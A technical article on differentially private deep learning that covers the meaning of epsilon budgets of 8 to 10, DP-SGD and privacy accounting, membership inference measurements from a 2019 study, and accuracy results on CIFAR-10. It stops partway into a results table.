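# Differential Privacy at Epsilon 8 to 10: Accuracy in Deep Learning and the Case for Cryptographic Alternatives

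## Differential privacy, private training and the meaning of epsilon

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much the result of a computation on personal data can depend on any single record. Someone who studies the result therefore learns little about whether a given person's record was included. The US Census Bureau, Google and Apple have all deployed it. Researchers also apply it to training neural networks, because a trained network can memorise parts of its training data and later reveal them. Private training adds random noise, which reduces accuracy. A number called the privacy budget, or epsilon (ε), controls this tradeoff, with a smaller ε giving stronger privacy but requiring more noise.

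Researchers who train image classifiers with differential privacy commonly report results at ε = 8, and practitioners often treat 10 as the upper limit. Doubts about whether a model trained with a budget of 8 to 10 is usable, and whether it is still private, underlie the argument for using encrypted computation instead, in which machines process data they cannot read.

### The guarantee

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, the paper that gave private training of deep networks its present form, use the following definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible outcomes,

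$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

In private training, M is the training run and the outcome is the final weights. The bound also holds with the two datasets swapped, so neither the presence nor the absence of a record can make any outcome much more likely. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for rare events that break the bound. Researchers usually set it below one over the number of training examples. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, and δ is usually set to 10⁻⁵ for it.

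The strength of the guarantee then depends on the factor e^ε, which is about 2.7 at ε = 1, 2,981 at ε = 8 and 22,026 at ε = 10. Suppose a telltale outcome, such as unusually high confidence on one patient's scan, would occur in one training run out of 10,000 if the scan were not in the data. Leaving δ aside, ε = 1 caps the chance of that outcome at just under 3 in 10,000 once the scan is in the data, while ε = 8 allows it to rise to about 30%. At ε = 10, the multiplication gives a number above one, which sets no limit, and the only remaining limit, above 99.99%, comes from applying the inequality to the outcome not occurring.

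These figures fit poorly with the usual advice. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) repeats a standard rule of thumb that ε should be "a small constant" and δ smaller than one over the size of the dataset. The paper's best-known results are at ε = 8. Their δ follows the rule, but the corresponding factor of e^8, about 2,981, is hard to call small.

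The literal reading, however, describes the worst case, which may be far from what happens. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) illustrates this with randomised response, a survey technique from 1965. A respondent gives the true answer with a certain probability and otherwise picks one of the other answers at random. For a yes-or-no question, two coin flips produce the truth 75% of the time, which corresponds to ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If the question is instead which of 3,790 emoji a person likes best, the reported emoji is wrong 99.92% of the time at the same ε. Getting the truth 75% of the time then requires an ε of about 9.3, so even a budget that looks enormous can leave a one-in-four chance that the answer is false.

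The example is sound but less reassuring than it seems. An observer with no prior knowledge had one chance in 3,790 of guessing the favourite emoji, and after seeing the response has three chances in four. Most people with something to hide would not consider that protection. The example does show that the same ε means different things depending on how many possibilities an attacker has to tell apart. A large ε may still hinder someone trying to reconstruct an entire photograph while offering little protection against someone who wants the answer to a single yes-or-no question.

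For a training set, the yes-or-no question is usually whether it contained a given example. An attack that tries to answer this is called membership inference. Differential privacy limits such attacks directly, because its definition compares a training run that includes the example with one that omits it. A standard formula converts ε into a cap on the attacker's success.

### One step of DP-SGD

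Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step takes a small batch of examples, computes the direction to move the weights to reduce the error on that batch (the gradient), and moves them a little that way. One step of DP-SGD, the private version, runs as follows.

1. The program draws a random batch. It includes each of the N training examples independently with the same small probability, so that the batch holds B examples on average.
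2. It computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch. Ordinary training needs only the average.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the clipping norm, the program shrinks it to length C and keeps its direction; shorter gradients stay as they are.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients.
5. It adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the sum. The standard deviation of the noise is σC, where σ is the noise multiplier.
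6. It divides by B and moves the weights against the resulting direction.

Let gᵢ be the gradient for example i, η the step size and z a vector of standard Gaussian noise. The update that De and colleagues use then changes the weights w by

$$\Delta w=-\frac{\eta}{B}\Bigl(\sigma C z+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{batch}} g_i\,\min\{1,\;C/\lVert g_i\rVert\}\Bigr),$$

where the factor that starts with "min" does the clipping.

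Without clipping, a single unusual example could produce a gradient of any length, and no fixed amount of noise would hide it. Clipping ensures that adding or removing one example changes the sum of the gradients by at most C, so noise proportional to C can hide the change. The private data affect the weights only through this sum, so protecting the data at that step is enough.

Clipping and adding noise both distort the gradient. If the clipping threshold C is too small, the average of the clipped gradients can point well away from the true direction, and the noise grows as C increases. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. Computing separate gradients also slows training. In their CIFAR-10 runs, the time for a pass over the data rose from about 40 seconds to about 180.

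### What the accountant does

Each training step reveals a little about the examples in its batch, and a run has thousands of steps. The total can be bounded because of composition, which means that several differentially private computations on the same data are also differentially private when combined. In the simplest version of the theorem, their epsilons and deltas add up, but over thousands of steps the sum is too large to be useful. A privacy accountant is a calculation that finds a tighter bound. It takes the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q = B/N, the number of steps T and the chosen δ, and returns an ε that the run provably does not exceed. In practice, researchers fix ε and δ first, then look for the combination of noise, batch size and number of steps that gives the best accuracy at those values.

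The accountant that Abadi and colleagues introduced follows the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of an outcome under the two datasets. This is a random quantity, since it depends on the noise that the program happens to draw. Certain statistics of it (the logarithms of its moments) add up exactly from step to step, and at the end a bound on the tail of the distribution turns their sum into an ε. Their main theorem states that, for a constant c and within a certain range of ε, the guarantee holds if

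$$\sigma \;\ge\; c\,\frac{q\sqrt{T\log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

To keep ε fixed, the noise therefore has to grow with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps require twice the noise. If the noise stays fixed, a longer run uses more of the privacy budget. With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, ε rises from 1.26 after 100 passes over the data to 2.55 after 400. This is awkward for deep learning, where people normally improve a mediocre model by training it longer.

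The best general theorem available before 2016 would have put the same two runs at 9.34 and 24.22. The noise and the model are the same, so the difference comes entirely from a better proof. Later accountants have tightened the figures further. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to private training, gives the example of a million training examples, batches of 5,000 and a noise multiplier of 1. After one pass, an accountant based on Rényi divergence (a close relative of the 2016 method) returns ε = 1.2, while a newer one that uses the full distribution of the privacy loss returns 0.59. After 100 passes the figures are 4.95 and 4.62. *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2019) points out that a model's actual privacy depends only on the noise. A published ε is an upper bound, and part of any improvement between an older paper and a newer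 one may come from the accounting method.

The usual calculation of the bound also assumes that each batch is a fresh independent draw. Many programs instead shuffle the data once and work through it in order, because this is faster. *How to DP-fy ML* describes it as common, though inaccurate, to report the stronger figure for these programs anyway. Abadi and colleagues, who introduced the method, also formed their batches by random permutation and assumed independent draws "for ease of analysis". Reported budgets also tend to leave out tuning, even though every trial run with a different learning rate or clipping norm uses the private data. De and colleagues state that their budgets do not include it. A reported epsilon of 8 may therefore be somewhat too high if the accountant was loose, or too low if the sampling or tuning did not match the proof.

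Differential privacy survives post-processing, which means that no calculation on the finished model can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. The owner can publish the weights, answer unlimited queries with them, compress the model or train it further on unrelated data, all without increasing ε. The standard analysis already assumes that an attacker sees every intermediate version of the weights, so researchers can also average those versions without increasing ε, and they often do so to smooth out the noise.

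### How 8 and 10 became customary

The figure of 8 appears in the experiments of Abadi and colleagues and does not seem to come from any calculation of acceptable risk. They reached 97% accuracy at ε = 8 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 67%, 70% and 73% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, 4 and 8. They called a single-digit privacy budget "modest", and by the standards of the time it was. By their estimate, an earlier system for training networks across several participants had a total privacy loss of several thousand per participant on MNIST.

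Later researchers kept the same values of ε, mostly so that they could compare results. *Noise is All You Need* (2024) uses 2, 4 and 8, noting that this is similar to Abadi and colleagues. De and colleagues report results at 1, 2, 4 and 8, and *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) compares its results with theirs at 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (October 2026) still tests its optimisers on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2025) propose that everyone report results at 1, 3, 5 and 8, since nobody can say whether 90% accuracy at ε = 1 is better or worse than 95% at ε = 2.

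The figure of 10 has a more practical origin. *How to DP-fy ML* sorts privacy budgets into three tiers. It considers the formal guarantee strong for ε up to 1 and "reasonable" up to 10. Above 10, it does not accept the guarantee alone as sufficient evidence that the data are anonymous, and it recommends further measures, such as attack tests, before release. It calls the limit of 10 a "currently undocumented but still widely used goal" and supports it with existing deployments and attack experiments. Its main example of a deployed model is the Spanish next-word predictor in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, at ε = 8.9. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) applies the same tiers to synthetic data.

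These tiers apply to budgets that protect everything one person contributed, or to datasets in which each person contributes at most one example, a condition people often omit when they cite them. The Gboard figure covers all the text on a device. The image experiments protect one image at a time, so if a person has twenty photographs in the training set, the guarantee for all twenty together is much weaker than the stated one. An epsilon of 8 on CIFAR-10 is therefore not directly comparable to 8.9 in Gboard.

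Experts have not settled on an ε of 8 to 10, although practitioners have. In 2020, *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* described even ε = 2 as relatively large, and noted the pressure to set ε as high as possible while still feeling that the guarantee is reasonable. *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022) considers only values of 1 or less safe, and found the loss of accuracy at those values unacceptable. *Position* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022), which critiques private learning that relies on public data, calls 8 "fairly weak". For *We Need a Standard* (2025), Dibia, Lu and colleagues interviewed twelve specialists with at least five years' experience each. The specialists agreed that anyone who deploys DP should disclose ε, δ and what counts as one record, but they reached only limited agreement on the normal values for some parameters.

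Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy*, still find no standard approach to choosing ε. They propose that the data holder first decide what odds of learning something sensitive an adversary may reach, and then convert those odds into a budget. Cyffers thinks the search for the right number is a distraction because only the order of magnitude matters. On this view, readers should pay more attention to what the budget covers, since researchers can always obtain a smaller ε by protecting less. In the 2026 comparison with De and colleagues, for example, equal budgets give different guarantees because DP-SGD protects both the images and their labels, whereas the newer method protects only the images.

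Because so many published results use ε = 8, they seem useful for comparing training methods fairly, but their number is not evidence that ε = 8 is safe. The formal guarantee is weak at that level, so the case for privacy must also rely on evidence of what real attacks achieve.

### What to compare the accuracy with

The accuracy gap is the difference in test accuracy between a private model and a non-private one, and its size depends heavily on which non-private model is chosen. Three comparisons are in use, and each measures something different.

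The narrowest comparison is with the same network trained without noise or clipping, which isolates how much accuracy the privacy mechanism loses. It can understate that loss if the researchers limit the non-private network too. Abadi and colleagues took the early layers from a network trained on a related public dataset and retrained only the later ones, reaching 73% on CIFAR-10 with privacy and 80% without. The same architecture, trained in full and without privacy, reached about 86%. The non-private baseline in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* omits momentum and weight decay, two routine aids to training, and is less accurate as a result. Such choices are reasonable because they hold everything but the noise constant, but the resulting gap is smaller than the one a practitioner would face.

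Without a privacy requirement, a practitioner would use the best non-private model available, so comparing with that model shows what the data owner gives up by insisting on DP. In 2016 the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 96.5%, which widens the gap from 7 points to more than 23.

The remaining comparison is with the best model that uses no private data, which by definition has ε = 0 with respect to those data. Tramèr and colleagues observe that CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images from the internet, classifies CIFAR-10 with 96.2% accuracy without having trained on it. If a privately trained model cannot beat that, the private data have contributed nothing, so Mokhtari and colleagues want researchers to track this baseline. It is hard to beat on everyday photographs, which are abundant on the internet, and much easier to beat on specialised medical images. It also gives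 no privacy protection to the people whose pictures are in the public training set.

The table applies all three to the best result that De and colleagues obtained on CIFAR-10 without outside data, 81.4% at ε = 8.

| Comparison model | Accuracy | Gap | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, ordinary training | above 95% | more than 13.6 points | more than 3.7 |
| Best non-private model trained on CIFAR-10 alone | about 99% | about 17.6 points | about 19 |
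| CLIP, with no CIFAR-10 training images | 96.2% | 14.8 points | about 4.9 |

The last column is there because differences in percentage points can mislead when accuracies are high. In the 2016 experiments, privacy reduced accuracy by fewer points on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 but increased errors by a larger factor. On MNIST the private model scored 97% and its non-private counterpart 98.3%, a gap of 1.3 points. Their error rates were therefore 3% and 1.7%, so the private model made nearly 1.8 times as many mistakes. On CIFAR-10 the accuracies were 73% and 80%, a gap of 7 points, but the error rates were 27% and 20%, a ratio of only 1.35. For someone who has to deal with the mistakes, such as a bank that reads cheques, the loss on MNIST was the more serious one.

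When accuracy is close to perfect, a handful of test images can change an error ratio a lot. The 19 in the table would drop to about 9 if the best non-private model scored 98% instead of 99%. Ratios are also easy to miscalculate. Tramèr and colleagues compare a private accuracy of 39.2% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 86.7% for the best non-private model trained on the same data, and describe the error rate as almost six times higher. Those accuracies correspond to error rates of 60.8% and 13.3%, so the ratio is about 4.6.

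## The 2019 study that found no acceptable trade-off

In 2019 Jayaraman and Evans, two computer scientists at the University of Virginia, concluded that private training methods "rarely offer acceptable utility-privacy trade-offs for complex learning tasks". They wrote that large privacy budgets preserved accuracy but gave "little effective privacy", while small ones made the models useless. If this holds in general, a budget of 8 to 10 is a poor trade-off, and people who handle sensitive data have good reason to look at other technologies. However, their experiments were small, and they reworded that conclusion in a revision dated two days before the conference where they presented the work.

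### The budgets in earlier papers

Jayaraman and Evans first collected the privacy budgets (ε) that other researchers had used. For simple yes-or-no classifiers, ε ranged from 0.05 to 1, but those results depended on favourable conditions, such as few input features and an error function with a single minimum. For harder tasks, several classifiers needed ε = 10, one neural-network system used 100, and another used 369,200. However, one group trained neural networks at ε = 1 by replacing their non-linear parts with polynomials, which can limit what a network learns.

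Privacy budgets fell sharply once researchers adopted Abadi and colleagues' accountant. The survey lists seven deep-learning papers that used it, with ε between 2 and 21.5. Three used ε = 8 on at least one dataset. Jayaraman and Evans wanted to know whether attackers could exploit the lower noise that tighter accounting allows.

### How the experiments worked

The study used two datasets, each with 100 classes. CIFAR-100, a harder version of CIFAR-10, has 500 photographs of each of 100 kinds of object. The researchers reduced each photograph to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising many correlated measurements with a few numbers. Purchase-100 has 200,000 shopping records covering 100 frequently bought products, and the task is to assign each customer to one of 100 shopping styles. The researchers drew 10,000 records from each dataset for training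 and another 10,000 for testing.

They trained two models on each dataset, a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) and a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 units. They varied ε from 0.01 to 1,000, held δ at 10⁻⁵, clipped each example's gradient to length 1, and repeated every run five times.

They also compared four ways of accounting for ε: naïve composition, which sums the steps' budgets; advanced composition, an older theorem whose total grows more slowly; Rényi DP, which is essentially the accountant of Abadi and colleagues; and zero-concentrated DP, a related but looser method. For each target ε, they calculated how much noise each method required and trained a model with that amount, so a looser method produced a noisier model at the same stated budget.

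Two measures summarise the results:

$$\text{accuracy loss}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy of private model}}{\text{accuracy of non-private model}},\qquad \text{privacy leakage}=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}.$$

Accuracy loss is a proportion, unlike the accuracy gap. A loss of 0.5 means that the private model is half as accurate as the non-private one. In the second formula, TPR is the share of training records that an attacker correctly labels as members, and FPR is the share of outside records that the attacker wrongly labels as members. Random guessing gives a leakage of zero. Jayaraman and Evans give the example of an attacker who correctly labels all of 100 members but mislabels 30 of 100 outsiders, for a leakage of 0.7. In the study, the attacker faced 20,000 records, half of them members.

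The study used two membership inference attacks and one attribute inference attack. In the first membership attack, which Reza Shokri and colleagues published in 2017, the attacker trains several "shadow" models on similar data, compares their confidence on records they were and were not trained on, and trains another network to recognise the difference. The second, from Samuel Yeom and colleagues in 2018, needs only the model's average error on its training data, known as the training loss. The attacker labels a record a member if the model's loss on it is below that average. In the attribute inference attack, the attacker recovers a missing field of a record by trying every possible value and keeping the one that brings the loss closest to the training average.

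### What the models lost and leaked

Without differential privacy, the CIFAR-100 network classified 100% of its training images correctly but only 16.8% of the test images, because it had largely memorised the training data. Logistic regression scored 22.5% in training and 15.5% in testing, so it did nearly as well on new images with far less memorisation.

The table shows the CIFAR-100 results under Rényi accounting, the tightest of the four methods. The private accuracies were calculated by applying the reported accuracy losses to the non-private scores. The exposure columns show how many of the 10,000 training records the loss-based attack identified consistently across the five runs, at a false positive rate of 5%.

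| ε | Network: test accuracy | Network: records exposed | Logistic regression: test accuracy | Logistic regression: records exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0 | 7.6% | 122 |
| 5 | 5.9% | 79 | 13.0% | 304 |
| 10 | 7.9% | 108 | 14.1% | 329 |
| 100 | 11.4% | 205 | 15.5% | 456 |
| 1,000 | 12.8% | 269 | 15.5% | 530 |
| No privacy | 16.8% | 7,349 | 15.5% | 704 |

At ε = 10 the network lost 53% of its accuracy. In the slides of their talk, Jayaraman and Evans put its leakage at 0.07, compared with 0.72 for the non-private network. Private training therefore stopped most of the attack but badly damaged the network. Larger budgets recovered only part of the accuracy. The paper's text gives a loss of about 24% at ε = 100 for the best private versions, but its results table shows 32% there and 24% only at ε = 1,000. At that budget, leakage had risen to 0.399, and about 74% of the records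 the attacker labelled as members were members.

Logistic regression did much better, losing 9% of its accuracy at ε = 10. It was still nearly twice as accurate as the private neural network and within three percentage points of the study's best non-private model on CIFAR-100, so someone limited to that privacy budget could have chosen the simpler model and given up little accuracy. However, the noise had little leakage to prevent. Leakage was 0.06 with noise and only 0.12 without it, and 56% of the attacker's positive guesses against the non-private version were correct, compared with 50% expected by chance.

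The losses on Purchase-100 were larger. Logistic regression lost 28% of its accuracy at ε = 10, falling from 69.5% to about 50%, and the network approached its non-private accuracy of 60.5% only at ε = 1,000. Networks probably lose more accuracy partly because they are larger. The CIFAR-100 network had 103,936 weights, while the logistic regression had about 5,000. DP-SGD adds noise to every weight's gradient, so at the same noise multiplier the network's noise vector was more than four times as long, but its clipped gradients were no larger.

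### Two versions of the conclusion

*When Relaxations Go Bad* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2019), an early version of the same study from March, reported much larger losses. At ε = 10 on CIFAR-100, logistic regression lost 89% of its accuracy and the neural network lost 80%. By August, the losses were 9% and 53% on the same datasets and at the same budget. Between the two versions, Jayaraman and Evans changed how they clipped gradients and calculated the Rényi budget. They thank Úlfar Erlingsson, then at Google, for convincing them to clip each example's gradient separately. When they clipped whole batches, the logistic regression models learned nothing useful.

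The published wording did not fully reflect the new results. The abstract repeats the March version's sentence about "little effective privacy" almost unchanged. The text also states that, for logistic regression on CIFAR-100, no ε gives any effective privacy to a model that does better than guessing. That claim was fair to the March results, but in the August results, a model at ε = 10 was 14 times as accurate as a random guess and leaked about half as much as the non-private version.

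In the revised version, Jayaraman and Evans dropped that claim and rewrote the abstract. They now write that settings that keep most of the accuracy "provide meaningless privacy guarantees", and their main finding is a "huge gap" between the leakage the theory permits and the leakage attacks can measure. They add that the measured leakage is still relatively low.

The two abstracts make different claims. "Little effective privacy" implies that training at ε = 10 protects data from attackers hardly better than training with no privacy at all. The paper's measurements on the CIFAR-100 network contradict this, since leakage fell from 0.72 to 0.07. The revised phrase, "meaningless privacy guarantees", is about the proof, and means that the stated ε is not evidence of protection, even though the noise may protect people well in practice. The revised claim is better supported, but it makes a weaker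 case for giving up on private training.

The published abstract also said that "relaxed definitions" of differential privacy, meaning the newer accounting methods, increase the measured leakage. Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) replied in *That which we call private* that this misreads the experiment. At a fixed ε, models trained using the tighter methods leak more only because those methods allow less noise to be added, and the noise alone determines how much a model leaks.

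To show this, they rearranged the CIFAR-100 results for logistic regression so that each row compared models with roughly the same noise. Among models that had lost about half their accuracy, the loss-based attack exposed between 122 and 157 records under every accounting method. The stated budget for these models was 100 under naïve or advanced composition, 10 under zero-concentrated DP and 1 under Rényi accounting. The network results were similar. Naïve composition at ε = 500 and Rényi accounting at ε = 10 gave nearly identical losses. The failures under the two older methods therefore reflect outdated proofs, and the Rényi results are the ones relevant to current practice.

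Jayaraman and Evans accept the point in their revision, where they call the variants "just different techniques for analyzing the composition". Their practical warning still holds in a narrower form, because a developer who switches to a tighter accountant and reduces the noise to keep ε at 8 gets a model that leaks more information.

### What the guarantee permits

The "huge gap" depends partly on which theoretical limit one uses. Jayaraman and Evans plotted a bound of e^ε − 1 on the attacker's advantage. It passes 1 at an ε of about 0.7, and since leakage cannot exceed 1, it sets no limit beyond that point. Erlingsson and colleagues derived a better one. Differential privacy implies that TPR is at most e^ε · FPR + δ. Rearranging this gives the smallest FPR that an attacker can have for a given TPR, and subtracting that from the TPR gives

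$$\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}\;\le\;1-e^{-\varepsilon}+\delta e^{-\varepsilon}.$$

At ε = 1 the limit is about 0.63, which is a real restriction. It rises to 0.9997 at ε = 8 and 0.99995 at ε = 10, so even with the better formula, the guarantee is still very weak at the budgets practitioners favour.

The same inequality also works in reverse. An attack that achieves an advantage of γ proves that

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\ln\frac{1-\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

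For the CIFAR-100 network with a stated ε of 10, the measured leakage of 0.07 shows only that the true ε is at least about 0.07. Even at a stated ε of 1,000, the measured leakage of 0.399 gives a lower bound of only about 0.5. Erlingsson and colleagues repeated the logistic regression experiment on Purchase-100 and found a similarly wide range between the lower bound and the stated ε. Their model at ε = 10 kept 71% of the baseline's training accuracy, and the attack correctly identified 7.8% of members at a false positive rate of 5%. From this they calculated a lower bound of 0.04. For the same amount of noise, naïve composition would have given an ε of 8,421.

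Either the proof is too pessimistic or the attacks were too weak, and these experiments cannot show which. Jayaraman and Evans warn that stronger attacks may exist. Erlingsson and colleagues emphasize more that worst-case bounds are loose for ordinary data.

### How far the finding reaches

The training sets were small, so each batch used a larger share of the data and the same ε required more noise. The study used batches of 200 from 10,000 records, or 2% per step. With all 50,000 images in the CIFAR-100 training set, the same batch size would have used 0.4% per step and required less noise. The study used the remaining records to train the shadow models.

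The baseline was also weak. Reducing each photograph to 50 numbers discards much of the detail that image classifiers use, and the networks had no convolutional layers, which are designed for images. The paper calls its 16.8% accuracy competitive, but compares it with another network built for a study of attacks, which reached about 20% with 29,540 training images. The proportional loss from such a low baseline is a poor guide to how much accuracy a good image classifier would lose.

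The study used the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights, that worked best for the non-private models in the private ones too. It also kept the learning rate, batch size and clipping norm the same for every ε. Fixing these settings makes it easier to compare the accounting methods, but the study did not look for the settings that work best with noise. That probably explains part of the network's loss of 24% at ε = 1,000, because a budget that large requires very little noise.

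None of the final experiments used pre-training, although Abadi and colleagues had used it for CIFAR-10. Jayaraman and Evans explain the decision with a test on Purchase-100. A model pre-trained on a separate set of purchase records and then trained privately scored 73.6%, while training on the separate records alone gave 73.8%, so the private training added nothing. This is a fair warning that a privately trained model's accuracy can come entirely from pre-training. The test is less informative about cases where the public and private data differ, because here both sets came from the same source and the private records contained little new information.

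The severe overfitting also affects the privacy results, because a network that scores 100% in training and 16.8% in testing performs so differently on training records that membership is easy to detect. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that overfitting is the main source of the attacker's signal on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 baselines, while models that met deployment standards gave almost no reliable sign of membership. The starting leakage of 0.72 is therefore high, and a well-built model would have less leakage for noise to remove.

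The even split between members and outsiders also favours the attacker. In one run at ε = 1,000, the loss-based attack flagged 6,150 of the 10,000 members and 2,126 of the 10,000 outsiders, so about three-quarters of the candidates it flagged were members. If only one candidate in ten had been a member, the same error rates would have reduced that share to about a quarter. The authors chose the even split to examine a high-risk situation.

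The experiment also understates the danger because its attacks were simple and an average over 10,000 records can hide a few people who are much more exposed than the rest. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, chose the attacker's threshold more carefully and added a test of whether a record lies near a local minimum of the loss. Their combined attack could identify members with high confidence even in settings where other attacks appeared to fail. Attackers therefore now have better tools than the two attacks that produced the 2019 leakage figure of 0.07.

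### What later work changed

Later accuracy results contradict the broad claim that private training fails on complex tasks. De and colleagues reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 without outside data, which is well below the non-private standard but still useful. Part of the accuracy loss in the 2019 study came from methods that researchers have since improved. *How to DP-fy ML*, written four years later, still describes trade-offs "both real and perceived" as a reason few people train with differential privacy, and notes that the tricks for reducing them are scattered.

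The CIFAR-10 result does not show that every data owner can expect similar accuracy. De and colleagues had five times as many training images as the 2019 study and only ten classes. An organisation with 10,000 records, 100 classes and no related public data is much closer to the 2019 conditions, where a simple model at ε = 10 kept between 72% and 91% of its accuracy and a neural network on CIFAR-100 kept less than half. Better privacy accountants and attacks have not strengthened the formal guarantee at ε = 8, which is weak by the definition of differential privacy.

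## CIFAR-10 without outside data

Training a network on CIFAR-10 from random initial weights, with no outside images, has become the standard test of private deep learning. The best networks reach 81% to 83% accuracy at ε = 8, while similar networks score above 95% without privacy. The main obstacle is that the noise added for privacy is large compared with the gradient.

### Signal and noise in one training step

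Each coordinate of the averaged gradient carries noise with standard deviation σC/B, so in a network with p weights the noise has a total length of about

$$\frac{\sigma C\sqrt{p}}{B}.$$

The signal is the average of the clipped gradients. Its length is at most C regardless of the network's size, so extra weights add noise without raising that limit.

Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor (2026), in *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale*, measured the lengths of the signal and the noise at ε = 4. They used a Wide-ResNet-16-4, a 16-layer image classifier with about 2.75 million weights, and averaged over the first pass through the data. With C = 1, σ = 0.88 and batches of 256, the formula gives a noise length of 0.88 × 1,660 / 256, or about 5.7. The signal's length was 0.33, so the noise was about 17 times as long.

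| Batch size | σ | Signal, CIFAR-10 | Noise | Signal ÷ noise, CIFAR-10 | Signal ÷ noise, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 5.71 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1,024 | 1.38 | 0.57 | 2.23 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 2,048 | 1.83 | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| 4,096 | 2.49 | 1.76 | 1.01 | 1.75 | 0.20 |

Larger batches help because the noise is divided among more examples. A batch of 4,096 also uses more of the data at each step, so σ has to rise to keep ε at 4. But σ rises only 2.8-fold while the batch grows 16-fold, so the noise in the averaged gradient falls by a factor of almost six.

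The signal of 1.76 is puzzling, because an average of gradients clipped to length 1 cannot be longer than 1. Shanmugam and colleagues may have measured it before clipping, or may have clipped each layer separately. Even if the signal were 1, it would be about as long as the noise at a batch size of 4,096, which is still a much better ratio than at a batch size of 256.

A network can learn even when the noise is much larger than the signal, because the noise points in a new random direction at each step and partly cancels out over time, while the signal points in similar directions. With batches of 256, plain DP-SGD reached 39.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. It did no better with batches of 4,096, at 39.3%, because Shanmugam and colleagues kept the number of passes over the data fixed. The larger batches gave less noisy steps but only a sixteenth as many. To benefit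 from large batches, researchers also have to retune the learning rate and the length of training.

The last column of the table helps explain why harder tasks lose more accuracy. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10, so the noise is the same, but at a batch size of 4,096 the signal is nearly nine times weaker. The noise depends on the privacy budget, the batch size and the network, not on the difficulty of the task. With 100 classes and 500 images of each, the individual gradients probably point in more directions and cancel when averaged. Shanmugam and colleagues cite 42.0% at ε = 8 as a leading CIFAR-100 result without outside data, about half the best figure for CIFAR-10.

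### How De and colleagues raised accuracy

Many researchers had concluded from the √p in the formula that private training needs small networks or handcrafted image features. In 2022, De and colleagues at DeepMind showed that a large standard network could do better. They started with a 40-layer network, Wide-ResNet-40-4, and added five changes one at a time. They trained it at ε = 8 on 45,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images and measured accuracy on the other 5,000. Each figure below is the median of five runs.

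| Change | Validation accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting network, batches of 256 | 50.8% | |
| Group normalisation | 66.3% | 15.5 |
| Batches of 4,096 | 70.0% | 3.7 |
| Weight standardisation | 71.2% | 1.2 |
| 16 altered versions of each image | 78.4% | 7.2 |
| Averaging the weights over time | 79.7% | 1.3 |

More than half of the improvement came from replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation. Most image classifiers at the time used batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values using averages over the whole batch. DP-SGD rules this out because one image then affects the gradients of all the others, so clipping no longer limits its influence. But deep networks train poorly without any normalisation. Group normalisation rescales the values within a single image, which keeps the gradients separate and restores much of the benefit.

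The larger batch raises the signal relative to the noise. In tests with the smaller Wide-ResNet-16-4, accuracy kept rising up to batches of 16,384. Weight standardisation, which rescales the weights of each filter, partly replaces batch normalisation, especially at large batch sizes. Its gain of 1.2 points is about the same as the typical variation between runs, so the evidence for this change alone is weak.

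The second-largest gain came from a new way of using altered images. Ordinary training randomly crops or flips each image so that the network does not depend on exact pixels. This lowered accuracy under DP-SGD, probably because it makes the gradients more variable, so training needs more steps. De and colleagues instead compute the gradients for 16 versions of an image, average them and clip the average. The image still contributes a single vector no longer than C, so ε stays the same. If they clipped the 16 gradients separately and added them, the image could have up to 16 times as much influence, and hiding it would take more noise.

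The last change keeps a running average of the weights, which smooths out the noise. It also reduced the standard deviation between runs from 0.9 to 0.2 points.

The final network scored 81.5% on its own training images, less than two points above its validation accuracy. By contrast, the non-private CIFAR-100 network in the 2019 study had perfect training accuracy but poor test accuracy. Noise prevents a private network from fitting even its training images, so methods that discourage memorisation help little. De and colleagues removed two such methods, weight decay and dropout, after finding that they reduced accuracy.

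### Accuracy at each budget

De and colleagues retrained on all 50,000 training images before evaluating on the official test set. Their best model used batches of 16,384, nearly a third of the dataset, and 32 versions of each image. The last two columns below use the better of the two networks at each privacy budget and compare its error rate with that of a non-private Wide-ResNet-40-4, which is at most 5%.

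| ε | Wide-ResNet-16-4 | Wide-ResNet-40-4 | Error rate | Errors relative to non-private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
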